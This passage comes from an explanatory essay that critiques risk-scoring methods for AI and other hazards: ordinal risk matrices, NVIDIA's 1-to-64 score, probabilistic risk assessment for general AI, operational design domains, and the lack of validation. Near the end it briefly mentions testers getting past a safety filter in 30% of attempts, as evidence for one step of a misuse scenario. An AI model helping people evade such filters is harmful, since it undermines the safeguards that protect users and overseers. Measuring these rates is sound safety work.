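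The ranges are also too wide to support any ranking in the second row. Each band spans a factor of ten in likelihood and another factor of ten in deaths, so the upper end of a total is about 250 times (10 × 10^1.4) the lower end. The published lower end for the uncrewed ship in that row is 10,000 times smaller than this ratio implies, apparently because of a misprint. Barker and colleagues say that totals should support detailed assessments, not replace them.

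### Multiplying ranks

Many organisations rank each hazard by likelihood and by severity instead of estimating probabilities. They then place the hazard in a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, or multiply the two ranks to get a score.

Such ranks are *ordinal*. They put hazards in order, but the step from 1 to 2 may differ in size from the step from 2 to 3, so multiplying the ranks is hard to justify. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with this kind of assessment, including range compression, where very different risks get the same rank, and risk inversion, where the smaller risk gets the higher score.

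An example shows how an inversion arises. Suppose likelihood rank 1 means a probability below 0.1%, rank 2 up to 1%, rank 3 up to 10%, and rank 4 above 10%. Severity ranks 1 to 4 start at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of harm.

| Hazard | Likelihood rank | Severity rank | Score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% chance of 1,000 units | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 2% chance of 10 units | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.2 |

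The first hazard has more than four times the expected harm of the second but a lower score. An engineer who fixes hazards in order of score, highest first, would therefore start with the one with less expected harm.

Adding the ranks would be better here. Each rank stands for a factor of ten, so the ranks behave like logarithms, and adding them corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities. Both hazards then score 5, so they tie instead of being ranked in the wrong order, but hazards with equal sums can still differ by up to a factor of 100.

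AI developers use scores of this kind too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed documents in which twelve companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks from AI. One of the twelve is NVIDIA, whose scheme gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, explain the calculation:

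risk = likelihood × severity × observability

Likelihood runs from 1 for "very low probability" to 4 for "high probability". Severity is the sum of two scores, one for how long the hazard lasts and one for how suddenly it starts. Observability is the sum of a score for how hard the hazard is to detect and a score for how hard it is to predict. Each of these four scores is 0.5, 1 or 2, so severity and observability also run from 1 to 4.

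The severity score doesn't measure the amount of harm. A permanent scratch that appears instantly gets the maximum of 4, while pollution that slowly and permanently poisons a town gets 2.5. The formula also understates large differences in risk. If monitoring catches 99.9% of one hazard's occurrences and none of another's, the risk differs by a factor of 1,000, but observability can change the score by a factor of at most four.

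Simkin and colleagues illustrate the method with disinformation, where three safeguards reduce the score from 49 to 5. The scoring table can't produce 49, because its two highest possible scores are 48 and 64. The drop in score doesn't mean that the probability or the harm falls by about 90%.

### When nobody knows the frequencies

Simkin and colleagues argue that the exact size of a single risk is of little use to an engineer, because people perceive risks differently. They think it is more useful to compare different kinds of risk on one scale and see which trade-offs a safeguard involves, and they don't present their scores as measurements. For someone who has to choose between two safeguards, a rough score may well be better than none.

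The case for coarse probability bands is stronger for events that have never happened. There is no record of AI-enabled attacks on power grids from which to calculate a frequency, so an estimate such as 0.37% would suggest knowledge that nobody has. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) therefore uses bands that each cover a factor of ten. It also notes that for a global catastrophe, a decision rarely depends on the precise probability.

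This is a good argument for bands, but not for multiplying ranks. An analyst who can say only that a probability lies between 0.1% and 1%, and the harm between 100 and 1,000 units, can multiply the ends of the bands and report an expected harm between 0.1 and 10 units. The width of that range shows readers how uncertain the estimate is, which they can't see from a score of 2 × 3 = 6 based on the same two judgements.

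Krisper would go further and replace risk matrices with fully quantitative methods. Bands with numerical limits already provide much of the benefit, because analysts can check them against a count if one becomes available, which they can't do with a rank labelled "medium probability".

### A risk level for a general AI system

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt *probabilistic risk assessment*, a method from nuclear power and spaceflight, to general-purpose AI systems such as large language models. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, its access to the outside world and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they write down scenarios that lead step by step to harm, and estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it:

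P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

Suppose the three estimates are 50%, 10% and 4%. The scenario's probability is their product, 0.2%, over the period of the assessment, perhaps one year or five. This falls in the likelihood band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the scenario would kill about 1,000 people, its severity level is 3 of 6, which starts at 700 deaths. A fixed table combines the likelihood band and severity level into a *risk level* from 0 to 9, here 5.

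The table avoids the worst effects of multiplying ranks, but it can still give a higher level to a risk with fewer expected deaths. A 20% chance of 700 deaths gets level 7, while a 0.02% chance of 3.5 million deaths gets level 6, although the second risk has five times as many expected deaths. The likelihood bands also have a gap between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. A 1 in a billion chance of 500 million deaths falls into this gap, and would get level 6 if the assessor rounded the probability up and level 0 if they rounded it down.

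The method combines scenarios by taking the highest risk level, first within each group of scenarios and then for the whole system. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that mild scenarios can't dilute a severe one, as they would in an average. But like RiskML's rule of keeping the largest product, the maximum doesn't account for the number of scenarios. With ten independent scenarios like the one above, the chance that at least one occurs is 2%, which would be level 6, but the method still gives level 5.

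A reader can notice this because the report also counts the scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity. It also lists results separately for six kinds of damage to society, such as failures of infrastructure or public health. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a single figure for the whole system loses critical information.

When several assessors disagree, they compare their reasons and use the highest estimate that remains after discussion. This guards against underestimating a risk, but it also means that a larger team will tend to report higher levels for the same system, so comparing two systems is fair only if similar teams assessed them.

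### Limits, guarantees and operating conditions

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends that developers describe the causal path from a hazard to the harm and estimate each scenario's likelihood and severity, accounting for how the steps depend on each other. Capability test results are only one input to this calculation, because they don't cover what attackers want or how well their targets can defend themselves.

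Under the paper's proposal, independent experts would audit the estimates, and regulators would compare them with limits set in advance. The worst outcomes would also need firm guarantees that don't rest on a probability, as in nuclear power and aviation. The paper concedes that such guarantees are hard to give for today's AI models because nobody designs their inner workings piece by piece.

Few such limits exist so far. Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI like most of that paper's authors, scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without such a limit, even a perfect estimate of expected harm can't show whether a system is safe enough.

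A general AI system has another problem that the robot cell doesn't: nobody has said where it will operate. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes to extend the operational design domain from automated cars to such systems. In place of rain and road types, the domain has five categories:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Application | the field of use, such as health or finance |
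| Users and agents | who uses, trains or supervises the system, and whom its data describe |
| Vector | the part through which harm can arise, such as training data or an interface |
| Protected characteristics | age, disability, race and others |
| Assets | what could be lost or damaged, such as data, money or equipment |

Assessors look for hazards in combinations of these categories. For example, a skin cancer classifier trained on too few images of darker skin may miss cancers on it. Assessors repeat the analysis for every intended use, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general.

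Each hazard then gets an index that combines a severity category with a frequency category, for example "2B" for critical and probable. This at least prevents anyone from multiplying the two. But Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods to others, and the categories don't show how often each combination occurs, which an analyst would need to know to calculate an average risk.

Khlaaf also argues that methods for random hardware failures don't suit AI because software fails systematically, meaning that the same flaw causes the same error whenever the conditions are right. Such failures can still have a probability, because the conditions that trigger the flaw occur with some frequency, as in Dong and colleagues' formula for misclassification.

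### Has anyone compared these estimates with outcomes?

None of these works compares its estimates with what later happened. The ship risks are invented, Khlaaf estimates no likelihoods, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* lists a validated link between laboratory tests and real-world risk as future work. Stelling and colleagues found that no company's framework gives probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios, so outsiders have no such scores to check.

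Wisakanto and colleagues call validating their estimates a significant hurdle. When they published the method, its software was in early user testing and the case studies were still to come. Estimates for the most severe scenarios will always be hard to validate. If the estimated chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 per year, a decade without one is almost as likely if the true chance is 1 in 1,000 as it is if the estimate is correct.

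The separate steps are easier to test. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, and an assessor could use that rate as evidence for one step of a misuse scenario. A company could compare it with the success rate in its own records, provided someone also searches for successful attempts that the filter didn't detect.
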